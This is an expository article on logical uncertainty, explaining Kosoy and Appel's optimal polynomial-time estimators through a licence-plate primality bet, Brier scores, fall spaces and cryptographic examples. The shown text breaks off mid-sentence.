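# Optimal predictions under limited computing power: bounded estimators and logical induction

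## How a settled question can have a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what a person already knows but that they have not had the resources to work out. For example, someone who reads a seven-digit number has all the information needed to determine whether it is prime, but may not know whether it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

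The theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators is an attempt to define a good estimate for a reasoner in that position. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, began it in forum posts in 2015. Kosoy and Appel set it out in full in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), which they revised until 2019 and published in a journal in 2020. Roughly, they call an estimate optimal when no other efficient method does noticeably better on average.

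### The number on the licence plate

Kosoy and Appel start with a bet between two friends who see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One friend bets that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) and offers odds of 10 to 1. He is not good at mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so he is guessing. The other friend wins ten units if the number is prime and loses one if it is not, so accepting the bet is profitable on average if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

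She cannot test the number in her head, but she can do a little. By the prime number theorem, roughly one integer in every ln N is prime in the neighbourhood of a large number N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the plate ln N is about 15.85, which gives 6.3%. The last digit is 9, so the number is odd. Half of all integers are odd and every prime above 2 is among them, so the chance doubles. The same reasoning gives a factor of 3/2 once she has checked that 3 does not divide the number, and 5/4 for 5:

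1/15.85 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 23.7%

Kosoy and Appel round 1/ln N to 0.06 and get 22%. She should take the bet at either probability. At 23.7%, its expected value is about 1.6 units for each unit she risks. She loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28099, not a prime.

Had she worked longer before answering, her estimate would have moved. Division by 7, 11 and 13 leaves a remainder each time and raises the chance to 32.9%. Division by every prime below 271, fifty-seven of them in all, raises it to 63.6%. The next division, by 271, comes out exactly, and the chance drops to zero. The number was the same throughout, and she made no new observation of the world; she only did more arithmetic. (The multiplication is a rule of thumb. Anyone who carried it through all the primes up to 2759, where the square root of the plate number lies, would get about 89% for a number that had survived every test, although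 such a number is certain to be prime.)

The example is also informal because a reasoner with a computer need not settle for an estimate of whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an algorithm that decides primality exactly in polynomial time, the usual standard of efficiency. The theory matters for questions that nobody knows a fast way to answer, such as whether the smaller of the two prime factors of a 600-digit number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4.

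### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not allow any of these figures between 0 and 100%. To a frequentist, who defines probability as how often something happens, the plate number is either prime or not, and there is no frequency to observe. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of confidence, but classical Bayesian theory allows uncertainty only when information is missing, and the plate number itself contains all the information needed to determine whether it is prime.

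*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking won't help, and we have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we have not done the calculation, thinking does help. Bayes' theorem applies only to the first case.

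The trouble in the second case comes from a basic law of probability. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "7614829 is composite". B is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including A. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the plate number is composite as that 1 + 1 = 2. The reasoner must be just as sure of every other theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

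Betting arguments lead to the same conclusion. Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone who breaks them, using a set of bets called a Dutch book. But Garrabrant and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that a bookmaker can also do this if he knows one logical fact that his customer doesn't. If the friend on the pavement had factored the number the night before, he could have offered his odds at no risk, so it matters to the story that he is guessing. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, later modeled fair bets on unproven statements and also considered traders who seek a sure profit with limited computing power.

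No computable probability distribution is fully consistent with a rich theory such as arithmetic, a point that *Embedded Agency* also makes, so any beliefs that a machine could hold must leave something out. One could still treat omniscience as an ideal that real reasoners should come as close to as they can, but an ideal of consistency does not by itself settle what they should leave out or what they should believe in the meantime.

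### Answers before 2015

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the law so that a reasoner has to respect an implication only once she has worked it out. She may give "prime" some probability until she divides by 271. This is close to how people reason. Garrabrant and colleagues put Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) in the same group. They object to the whole group because relaxing the law does not tell anyone which probability to hold before the proof arrives, so 1% or 99% for the licence plate would be as acceptable as 24%.

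Also in 1967, Leonard Savage proposed a stronger requirement, that a reasoner who cannot work out a distant digit of π should give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, in line with how often similar claims turn out true. The 24% for the plate is likewise a frequency among numbers that look alike to someone who has checked only a few divisors.

Another line of work tried to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language at once. Haim Gaifman defined coherence for such assignments in 1964, and forty years later, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, he considered reasoners with limited deductive power. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) looks for a prior, an assignment of probabilities made before any evidence. Demski first considers a general-purpose prior over strings of bits and finds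 it unsuitable because it ignores the fact that the bits stand for sentences, so it would leave some probability on the negation of a sentence the reasoner has already accepted. His own proposal, as Jeremy Hahn describes it in workshop notes, draws sentences at random, with a weight that halves for every extra symbol, and skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier draws or already follows from them. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it belongs to the theory built up by the draws.

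In *Probabilities on sentences in an expressive logic*, Marcus Hutter and three co-authors ask for probabilities that agree with what the reasoner knows, reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1, allow learning from evidence, and let a universal claim gain support from its instances. They prove that assignments with all these properties exist, but Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can approximate such an assignment.

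These last two proposals are ideals for a reasoner with unlimited time. Once Demski's lottery has drawn the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem of arithmetic belongs to the theory, and the plate number is composite with probability 1. Only the sentences that the axioms leave undecided stay uncertain, which doesn't help the friend on the pavement. Kosoy and Appel judge that the earlier constructions either are much further from realistic algorithms than their own or have much weaker properties to justify the word "probability". Some of the earlier constructions need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any given program will ever stop. But Kosoy and Appel concede in a footnote that some of their own estimators rely on help that may be uncomputable.

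### Questions that someone can check

Kosoy and Appel's departure from this tradition begins with the choice of questions. They compare three sentences:

- 7614829 is prime.
- There are no odd perfect numbers. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.)
- There is no infinite size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. (This is the continuum hypothesis.)

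A bet on the plate number has a deadline because we can say in advance how long a direct test will take. A bet on whether an odd perfect number exists has no deadline, since finding one may take a very long time, and if none exists, no search will ever establish that. The parties could agree to accept a proof instead, but they would have to be completely certain that the axioms behind it are consistent, and they could not know beforehand whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find. A proof from the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle a bet on the continuum hypothesis, because those axioms neither prove nor refute it. So if a probability is the chance of winning a bet, it is far from clear what that bet would be for odd perfect numbers or the continuum hypothesis.

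So Kosoy and Appel work with classes of questions that can be encoded as strings of bits, each with a definite true answer, rather than with the sentences of logic. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement written largely by Kosoy, stresses that an optimal estimator gives probabilities to a whole family of questions at once, never to one question in isolation. Working with such classes lets Kosoy and Appel measure an estimate against the truth, but it limits their scope. They admit that assigning probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic would apply far more widely than most of their examples.

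### Five ideas from complexity theory and forecasting

Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty would need computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Kosoy and Appel take most of their vocabulary from that field.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the size k of the problem, such as k² or 5k³. For primality, k might be the number of digits. Trial division does not run in polynomial time. It needs up to a few hundred divisions by primes for a seven-digit number, but the work grows roughly tenfold with every two extra digits, which makes it infeasible for a hundred digits. Polynomial time is a loose standard, since an algorithm that takes k¹⁰⁰ steps also meets it. It also can't separate efficient methods from inefficient ones on a single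 number or a single size, because a program could store the answers for all seven-digit numbers in a table and look them up. The difference appears only in how the work grows with k, which is one reason the theory needs an infinite family of questions.

*Advice* is a string that an algorithm receives without having to compute it, and that depends only on the size k of the question. If all questions of size k had the same answer, one bit of advice would settle them, even if no program could compute that bit. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of advice as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand, which then lets the algorithm answer quickly, but they add that this interpretation works only when the advice is computable.

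A *negligible function* of k shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. The function 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition is useful because a negligible error multiplied by a polynomial number of repetitions is still negligible.

Complexity theorists often judge an algorithm by its worst case, the hardest input of each size. In *average-case complexity*, they instead judge it by how well it does on typical inputs, given a probability distribution over the inputs of each size. The right estimate depends on that distribution. If the licensing office chose its plate numbers by multiplying two large primes, the right estimate for 7614829 would be zero. Average-case theory requires exact answers on most inputs. Kosoy and Appel adopt its framework but require good estimates on inputs where exact answers may be infeasible to compute.

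The last idea, the *Brier score*, comes from weather forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really holds. To see why, let Y be the answer, μ its expected value and q the estimate. Then

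E[(q − Y)²] = (q − μ)² + 2(q − μ)·E[μ − Y] + E[(μ − Y)²] = (q − μ)² + E[(μ − Y)²],

because E[μ − Y] = 0. The last term does not depend on q, so the score is lowest at q = μ.

Other plausible measures of error can reward a forecaster for reporting something other than their actual belief. Under the absolute difference, for example, a forecaster who believes a statement has a 24% chance of being true does best to answer 0. The squared difference belongs to a family of measures, the Bregman divergences, that are proper for expected values in general as well as for probabilities. Kosoy and Appel overstate this when they call it the only such rule. It is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that depends solely on the gap between estimate and answer.

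In the proof Y is random, while the primality of a given number is not. The randomness comes from the draw of the question. Suppose that someone draws numbers from the neighbourhood of 7614829, keeps those that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, and asks about each one whether it is prime. The rule of thumb from the wager then gives these approximate scores:

| Primes tried | Estimate for 7614829 | Squared error on 7614829 | Average squared error over the draw |
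|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 23.7% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| also 7, 11, 13 | 32.9% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| all below 271 | 63.6% | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Each round of extra work makes the estimate for the plate number worse, but the same work halves the error over the whole draw, because it identifies most of the composite numbers and leaves the reasoner more confident about the rest. Someone who can see only the remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 cannot tell which of these numbers are prime, so by the proof above her best answer is 24% for all of them. Kosoy and Appel keep the squared error but limit how long she can compute instead of what she can see.

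## What makes a bounded estimate optimal

Kosoy and Appel start from the best answer that ordinary probability theory gives to someone who sees only part of a question.

### Seeing only part of a question

Suppose four equally likely questions have true answers 1, 0, 1 and 1. The reasoner learns only whether her question is in the first pair or the second, so she has to give the same estimate for both questions in a pair. She gets the lowest expected Brier score by estimating the pair's average answer, which is 1/2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

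| Question | True answer | Best estimate for the pair | Squared error | Constant estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 3/4 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | | 0.1875 |

Someone who saw nothing of the question could do no better than always estimating 3/4, while someone who saw all of it would have zero error. If question 2 came up half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the best estimate for the first pair would fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

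In general, let x be a question drawn from a distribution D, f(x) its true answer and m(x) the part that the reasoner sees. Her best estimate is the conditional expectation

P(x) = E[f(x′) | m(x′) = m(x)],

the average answer over all the questions that look the same to her as x. Kosoy and Appel observe that we can pick out the same function without mentioning conditional expectations at all. Take every function whose value depends on x only through m(x). P is the one with the lowest Brier score.

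This second description, unlike the formula, still works for a reasoner who can read the whole question but lacks the time to answer it. For her, m(x) is x itself and no other question looks like x, so the conditional expectation is just the true answer, which she can't compute. But we can still look for the function with the lowest Brier score among those that an efficient algorithm can compute. To do this, we need to define "efficient" and "lowest" carefully.

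### Estimation problems

Kosoy and Appel define a *word ensemble* (Definition 2.1) as a family of probability distributions Dᴷ over finite bit strings, which lets them cover questions of every size. The index K is a list of n whole numbers, and n is the *rank* of the ensemble. At rank 1, the single number is usually the size k of the question. At rank 2, the second number is usually the amount of computing resources available, so one can fix the question's size and study what happens as the reasoner gets more time.

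An *estimation problem* (Definition 2.2) is a word ensemble together with a bounded function f that maps each question to its true answer. For primality, Dᵏ could be the uniform distribution over the numbers with k binary digits, with f(x) = 1 if x is prime and 0 if not. When all the answers are 0 or 1, as here, complexity theorists call the pair a distributional decision problem. The answers can also be other numbers, such as the number of prime factors of x divided by its number of binary digits. An estimate of f(x) is then an expected value rather than a probability.

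### Time, coin tosses and advice

An estimator has to run in polynomial time, but it may also toss coins and receive advice. Kosoy and Appel set the limits on both with a *growth space* (Definition 2.3), a set Γ of functions from K to the whole numbers that meets four conditions:

- Γ contains the zero function, so an algorithm may always do without coins or advice.
- Γ contains the sum of any two of its members. An algorithm that runs two others in turn needs the coins and the advice of both, and this condition keeps the combination within the limits.
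- If Γ contains a function, it contains every smaller one.
- Every member of Γ is at most some polynomial. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time could not read more than that anyway.

The smallest growth space contains only the zero function. Others contain the functions bounded by a constant, by a multiple of the logarithm, or by a polynomial. One can also build a growth space from a reference function if a polynomial increase in the last number of K is enough to double the function (Definition 2.4). The logarithm qualifies because squaring k doubles log k.

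A permitted algorithm (Definition 2.5) has three parts. One program computes the estimate from K, the question, the coin tosses and the advice. A second program computes the number of coin tosses from K and the advice. The third part is a function that assigns an advice string to each K, and only this part may be uncomputable. Both programs must finish in time polynomial in K, however long the question is, so an estimator may have to answer a very long question without reading all of it.

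A separate program for the number of coins is needed because an algorithm could otherwise use that number as a source of advice. Suppose it could toss one coin at the sizes where some uncomputable fact holds and two coins at the others. It could then learn the fact by counting its coins.

Advice is at least as useful as coin tosses (Propositions 2.10 and 2.11). An estimator's score is an average over its coin tosses, so for each K some sequence of tosses does at least as well as the average. The advice can include that sequence, so the estimator no longer needs to toss coins.

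Kosoy and Appel note that allowing more advice makes optimality both easier and harder to achieve, because it admits more candidate estimators and also more competitors. An estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice may do worse than one that uses a little. The best result is an estimator that uses no advice and is still optimal when compared with algorithms that use a lot.

### Which errors to ignore

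If an optimal estimator had to have the lowest Brier score at every K, only an estimator that is right about every question at every size would qualify. An estimator that makes mistakes on numbers with 20 binary digits, for example, could be beaten by a competitor that copies it at every other size and uses a stored table of answers at size 20.

Disregarding finitely many sizes would not be enough either. An algorithm that tries all divisors up to k³ does a little better at every large size than one that stops at k², going up to k⁴ is better still, and there is no largest polynomial to stop at. So, unlike in the four-question example, there may be no lowest score among polynomial-time algorithms, and any usable definition of optimality has to allow a competing algorithm to score slightly better.

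Kosoy and Appel call the set of margins that count as small enough a *fall space* (Definition 2.8). It is an infinite set F of bounded, non-negative functions, each of them a function of the finitely many numbers in K. It has to meet three conditions:

- F contains the sum of any two of its members. Proofs often chain several comparisons together, each with its own error, and the total still has to be small enough to ignore.
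- If F contains a function, it contains every smaller non-negative one.
- F contains 2⁻ʰ for some polynomial h. An algorithm can write down only finitely many digits of an estimate, and it can imitate a given probability only roughly with finitely many coins. With h binary digits the error is about 2⁻ʰ.

Adding a function to itself repeatedly gives any multiple of it, so F contains every constant multiple of its members. F therefore also contains every bounded function that is nonzero at only finitely many K, because each such function is smaller than some multiple of 2⁻ʰ. So a competitor gains nothing by storing a finite table of answers.

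Nothing in these conditions forces the errors to shrink, though. The set of all bounded functions is a fall space too, and with that choice every estimator with bounded output would count as optimal. So a statement that some estimate is optimal means little until we know the fall space. Kosoy and Appel use three main kinds:

| Fall space | A function ε belongs if | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
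| F_neg, negligible errors | kᵈ·ε(k) tends to 0 for every d | 2⁻ᵏ | 1/(k+1)¹⁰⁰ |
| F_ζ, errors bounded by a given rate ζ (here 1/(k+1)) | ε ≤ Mζ for some constant M | 5/(k+1) | 1/√(k+1) |
| F_uni, errors small on average (question size j, computing budget k) | the sum over k ≥ 2 of ε(j,k)/(k log k) is at most M·log log p(j), for some constant M and polynomial p | 1/log(k+2) | 1/log log(k+4) |

Primality shows how much can depend on which errors we ignore. About 1.44/k of the numbers with k binary digits are prime, so an algorithm that always answers 0 has a Brier score of about 1.44/k. If we ignore errors of order 1/(k+1), we ignore that whole score, and the algorithm counts as having solved the problem. If we ignore only negligible errors, the algorithm isn't optimal, because the exact polynomial-time test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena beats it by about 1.44/k. We learn little from an estimate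 being optimal within some tolerance when the event's probability is about as small as that tolerance.

A fixed rate is more useful at rank 2, where the user can choose the accuracy. Let K consist of a question size K₀ and a number K₁, and suppose we ignore errors of order 1/(K₁+1). Raising K₁ makes this margin smaller but increases the running time, which may grow polynomially in both numbers.

F_uni weights the error at budget k by 1/(k log k). The weights for budgets up to N add up to about log log N, which grows very slowly but without limit, so an error that stays at 1% for every budget does not belong to F_uni. Some surprisingly large errors do belong. The error can equal 1 at every power of two, because powers of two are so sparse that their weights have a finite sum. For questions of size j, it can also equal 1 at every budget up to 2 to the power (log j)², which eventually exceeds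 every polynomial in j.

As a result, no function g(j) of the question size gives a budget that guarantees a small error, since an error that equals 1 exactly when k = g(j) still belongs to F_uni. A reader raised this point about an earlier averaged space in the comments on *Optimal predictor schemes*, a 2015 forum post, and the reply confirmed that no such function exists. Kosoy and Appel also define a stricter version, F_mon, which excludes these recurring lapses by applying the same condition to the largest error at any budget from k upwards. Because F_uni is more lenient, a polynomial increase in an algorithm's resources improves its score only by an amount that is negligible under F_uni, and their existence proofs depend on this.

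### The definition

With these pieces in place, Kosoy and Appel call a permitted algorithm P with bounded output an *optimal estimator* for the problem (D, f) if for every permitted algorithm Q there is a function ε in F such that, for every K,

E[(Pᴷ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Qᴷ(x) − f(x))²] + ε(K).

The averages are over both the question x, drawn from Dᴷ, and the coin tosses (Definition 2.11). The full name for such an estimator is F(Γ)-optimal, where Γ is now a pair of growth spaces, one for coin tosses and one for advice.

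The margin ε may depend on Q, so P may do much worse than an elaborate competitor at small sizes and catch up only later. But a single ε covers a whole *uniform family* of competitors (Definition 2.7), as long as the algorithms may use at least a constant amount of advice (Propositions 2.1 and 2.9). The members of such a family share the same limits on time, coins and advice and use only finitely many different programs, though their advice may differ. A single ε is enough because we can construct another algorithm whose advice identifies the strongest member at each K and includes that member's own advice. This algorithm is itself permitted, so P does at most some ε worse than it, and therefore at most ε worse than any member.

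If the Brier score of P itself lies in F, P is a *perfect estimator*. Every perfect estimator is optimal, because no competitor can score below zero. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect estimator effectively solves the problem. If we round its estimates to 0 or 1, a result is wrong only if the estimate was off by at least 1/2, which gives a squared error of at least 1/4, so the chance of a wrong result is at most four times the Brier score. When the allowed errors are negligible and the estimator uses neither coins nor advice, the problems that have a perfect estimator are exactly those in Heur_neg P, the class of problems that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a negligible chance of error.

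An optimal estimate of a yes-or-no question behaves like a probability, with two exceptions that Kosoy and Appel give in a footnote. First, it may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but this hardly matters, since moving it to the nearer end of the range never makes the score worse. Second, and more seriously, an estimate of exactly 1 does not guarantee that the answer is yes. The squared error of a confident mistake is at most 1, so an optimal estimator can make such mistakes if they are rare enough. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty for the same mistake would be infinite. Kosoy and Appel mention this option but don't pursue it because it creates other difficulties.

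### A question whose best estimate is one half

It is usually hard to prove that a particular algorithm is optimal, because this means showing that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better, and complexity theorists can rarely show this without unproven assumptions. Kosoy and Appel's example, Theorem 2.3, therefore relies on a standard assumption of cryptography.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. No polynomial-time algorithm, given the function's value at a random input, can find an input with that value, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, although nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

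Even if x as a whole is hard to recover from f(x), some of its bits may be easy to read off. A *hard-core predicate* is a bit B(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm given only f(x) can guess with probability noticeably above 1/2. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to get one from any one-way function. Their construction uses a second random string y of the same length as x and reveals both f(x) and y. The hidden bit is 1 if the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, only the third position has a 1 in both, so the bit is 1.

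Now let the question be the pair f(x) and y, and let the answer be the hidden bit. Kosoy and Appel require f to be one-to-one, so that f(x) determines x and every question has a definite answer. Someone with unlimited time could score zero by trying every x until one matched. The theorem is that an algorithm that always outputs 1/2, whatever the question, is optimal. The fall space here is F_neg, and the competitors may use any polynomial number of coin tosses but no advice.

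The constant 1/2 has a Brier score of exactly 1/4, whatever the answers are. The proof turns any algorithm that beats this into one that guesses the hidden bit:

1. Suppose that for infinitely many sizes k an estimator Q scores at most 1/4 − c/kᵈ, for some positive constant c and some power d.
2. Run Q to get an estimate q between 0 and 1, then guess "1" with probability q and "0" otherwise. Imitating the probability q with finitely many coins brings in an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, too small to affect the argument.
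3. If the hidden bit is b, the guess is wrong with probability |q − b|. An average is never more than the square root of the average square, so the overall chance of a wrong guess is at most √(1/4 − c/kᵈ), which is at most 1/2 − c/kᵈ.
4. So the guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + c/kᵈ at infinitely many sizes. That contradicts the assumption that the bit is hard-core.

For instance, an estimator that scored 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time. If the function is hard to invert even for algorithms with polynomial advice, the constant 1/2 is also optimal among estimators with polynomial advice (Theorem 2.4).

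We can use the same bit to rebuild the example of the four questions. Half the time, the question begins with a 0, followed by f(x) and y, and its answer is the hidden bit. The other half of the time, it begins with a 1 and its answer is 1. An estimator that gives 1/2 after a 0 and 1 after a 1 scores 0.125, as in the table. No efficient estimator does noticeably better, because the score in the easy half is already zero and the theorem rules out a noticeable improvement in the other half. The best estimates and the score are the same as in the original example, even though the reasoner there was unsure because she saw only part of the question and here she sees all of it.

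The example also shows that, if one-to-one one-way functions exist, some yes-or-no problems have an optimal estimator but no perfect one, because no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

Cryptographers have long used the fact that a hard computation can look random. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string, which no efficient algorithm can tell apart from a string of coin tosses. Kosoy and Appel describe their own concept as "in some sense complementary" to this. A generator is designed so that its output looks uniformly random, while an optimal estimator takes a given process, which may look only partly random, and computes the average that an efficient observer should expect. For a hard-core bit, which looks like a fair coin toss, the best estimate is 1/2.

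### Predictors and estimators

Most of these ideas appear under other names in forum posts from 2015. The earliest posts distinguish optimal predictors, which allow negligible errors, from those in *Quasi-optimal predictors*, which allow "quasinegligible" errors. *Optimal predictor schemes* covers both with one definition by introducing a variable "error space". The predictors in that post are families of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, with a separate circuit for each size of question. These families are equivalent to polynomial-time algorithms with polynomial advice. A "predictor scheme" has an additional parameter for computing resources, like the second number in a problem of rank 2.

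The weights in F_uni also date from 2015. In *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy (2015) averaged the error over budgets j with weights log log(j+1) − log log j, which are close to a constant multiple of 1/(j log j) for large j.

*Reflection with optimal predictors* then changed the terms. The version with the resource parameter had turned out to be much more important, so it became the "optimal predictor", and the original concept became the "flat optimal predictor". The meaning of "optimal predictor" therefore depends on the date of the post.

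The same post defines a "proto-error space" by the three conditions that Kosoy and Appel later used for fall spaces. The error spaces of the earlier posts also had to include the powers of any permitted error, including its square root. Negligible errors meet this condition because the square root of a negligible function is negligible, but errors of order 1/(k+1) do not, because 1/√(k+1) shrinks too slowly. Dropping the condition allowed fall spaces with a fixed rate, but a proof that takes the square root of an error must now do so explicitly.

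| 2015 posts | Kosoy and Appel's paper |
|---|---|
| Flat optimal predictor (at first "optimal predictor") | Optimal estimator, rank 1 |
| Optimal predictor scheme (later "optimal predictor") | Optimal estimator, rank 2 |
| Proto-error space | Fall space |
| Error space | Fall space that also contains the roots of its members |

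## Errors that no efficient test can detect

To check that an estimator is optimal, we have to compare it with every efficient competitor. Kosoy and Appel give a second definition based only on the estimator's own errors, which requires that no efficient observer could have predicted them. This definition comes from elementary geometry, and they use it in many of their proofs.

### The nearest efficient function

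We can treat a function on the questions as a vector with one coordinate per question. We define the inner product of two functions u and v as the average of their product, E[u(x)v(x)], and the functions are at right angles when this average is zero. The Brier score of an estimate is then its squared distance from the truth.

In the example of the four questions, the truth is (1, 0, 1, 1). The reasoner can tell only which pair her question belongs to, so her estimate must have the form (a, a, b, b). The estimates of this form make up a plane, and her best estimate is the point of the plane nearest to the truth, (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1). This point is the foot of the perpendicular from the truth to the plane, so its error (estimate minus truth) should be at right angles to every vector in the plane. The error is (−1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), and its inner product with (a, a, b, b) is (−a/2 + a/2 + 0 + 0)/4,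 which is zero for any a and b.

The constant estimate 3/4 fails this check. Its error is (−1/4, 3/4, −1/4, −1/4), whose inner product with (1, 1, 0, 0) is 1/8, so someone who can recognise the first pair can tell that the estimate is too high there on average. By Pythagoras' theorem, its score (0.1875) equals the best score (0.125) plus the squared distance between the constant estimate and the best estimate (0.0625).

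For a bounded reasoner, the efficient algorithms take the place of the plane. The comparison is reasonable because the sum of two polynomial-time algorithms also runs in polynomial time, but Kosoy and Appel offer it only as a guide. An algorithm that tosses coins can give different answers to the same question, so it isn't a function of the question. There may also be no efficient algorithm nearest to the truth, just as there may be none with the lowest score. Kosoy and Appel therefore define an optimal estimator as one whose error is nearly at right angles to every efficient algorithm.

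### A bet against the estimator

Take a permitted algorithm P with bounded output. It is an *F♯-optimal estimator* (read "F-sharp") if, for every permitted algorithm S with bounded output, the absolute value of

E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))]

is a function in the fall space F (Definition 2.13). The average is over the question and the coin tosses of both algorithms.

Kosoy and Appel interpret this as a game. The estimator outputs P(x). An adversary looks at the question and the estimate and chooses a stake S, positive if she thinks the estimate is too high and negative if she thinks it is too low. She then receives S times the error. For example, against an estimate of 24% that a number is prime, a stake of 1 wins her 0.24 if the number is composite and loses her 0.76 if it is prime. The estimator is F♯-optimal if no efficient adversary can win more than a negligible amount on average, where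 F defines what counts as negligible. The adversary may well know some of the answers, as the bookmaker with a factored plate number did, but this helps her only if she knows enough of them to affect the average.

The hard-core bit shows how this works. The estimate is always 1/2, and the adversary stakes 1 if she guesses that the bit is 0 and −1 if she guesses that it is 1. She wins 1/2 when she is right and loses 1/2 when she is wrong. If she is right with probability 1/2 + δ, her average winnings are

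(1/2)(1/2 + δ) − (1/2)(1/2 − δ) = δ.

δ is negligible for every efficient guesser, by the definition of a hard-core bit. A stake between −1 and 1 doesn't help the guesser, who could get the same average by tossing a biased coin to choose between the two extremes. So the constant 1/2 is F♯-optimal for negligible errors.

If P is deterministic, the adversary can compute the estimate by running P, so supplying it makes no difference. If P is randomized, the definition gives the adversary the estimate but not the random bits P used.

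### How the two definitions are related

Every F♯-optimal estimator is also optimal (Theorem 2.2). To see this, let P be F♯-optimal, let Q be any competitor, and write Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f). Squaring and averaging gives

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] − 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)].

Cutting off Q's extreme values doesn't make its score worse, so we can take its output to be bounded. An adversary who sees P(x) and runs Q can then stake P − Q, so the last average is an error in F. The middle term is never negative, so the score of P is at most the score of Q plus an error in F, and P is optimal. The proof uses no advice, and the result has the same fall space as the assumption.

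The other direction, Theorem 2.1, loses something. Let P be optimal and let S be an adversary whose stakes lie between −1 and 1. If she could win on average, we could use her stakes to correct P:

1. Take P − tS as a competitor, for some small number t. Since P is optimal, E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(P − tS − f)²] + ε for some ε in F.
2. The right-hand side equals E[(P − f)²] − 2t·E[(P − f)S] + t²E[S²] + ε.
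3. Cancel the first term and use S² ≤ 1. This leaves 2t·E[(P − f)S] ≤ t² + ε.
4. Give t the same sign as E[(P − f)S] and the size √ε. Then the adversary's average winnings are at most √ε.

The competitors P − tS for all allowed values of t form one uniform family, so by the result about uniform families, a single margin ε covers them all. We can therefore choose t based on ε without circularity, even though ε depends on the competitor. Computing the competitor also requires the value of t for each K, and there may be no efficient algorithm for finding it. Kosoy and Appel therefore round the size of t to a power of two, 2⁻ᵐ, and supply m and the sign of t as advice.

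The theorem therefore requires a function ζ, with values between 0 and 1/4, that is the square root of some function in F, and the growth space must allow ⌊log log 1/ζ⌋ bits of advice, with logarithms to base 2. ζ is the smallest step the competitor may need to take, and writing down m takes about log log 1/ζ bits. If we ignore errors of order 1/(k+1), we can take ζ to be about 1/√(k+1), and at k = 1,000,000 this comes to only three bits. Logarithmic advice is enough for any fall space.

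An F-optimal estimator is therefore F^(1/2)♯-optimal, where F^(1/2) contains the square roots of the functions in F. Negligible errors remain negligible after taking square roots, but errors of order 1/(k+1) grow to order 1/√(k+1). For example, suppose an estimator for the hard-core bit always answers 1/2 + 1/√(k+1) instead of 1/2. Apart from a negligible amount, its Brier score rises by 1/(k+1), which F allows, so it is still optimal. But an adversary who always stakes 1 wins about 1/√(k+1) on average. At k = 9,999, the score rises by 0.0001 and the adversary wins about 0.01 per question.

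### A fixed class of tests

In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a version of the orthogonality result in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, stated with explicit numbers rather than limits or polynomials. Kosoy and Appel are therefore a little unfair to earlier work when they write that nobody has systematically formalized the idea, well known to complexity theorists, that computational hardness often behaves like missing information.

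Their theorem starts with a finite set of questions, a probability distribution over them and a fixed class of tests, each of which gives every question a number between 0 and 1. Let f be any function with values between 0 and 1, however hard it is to compute. Then for every ε > 0 there is an estimate h such that

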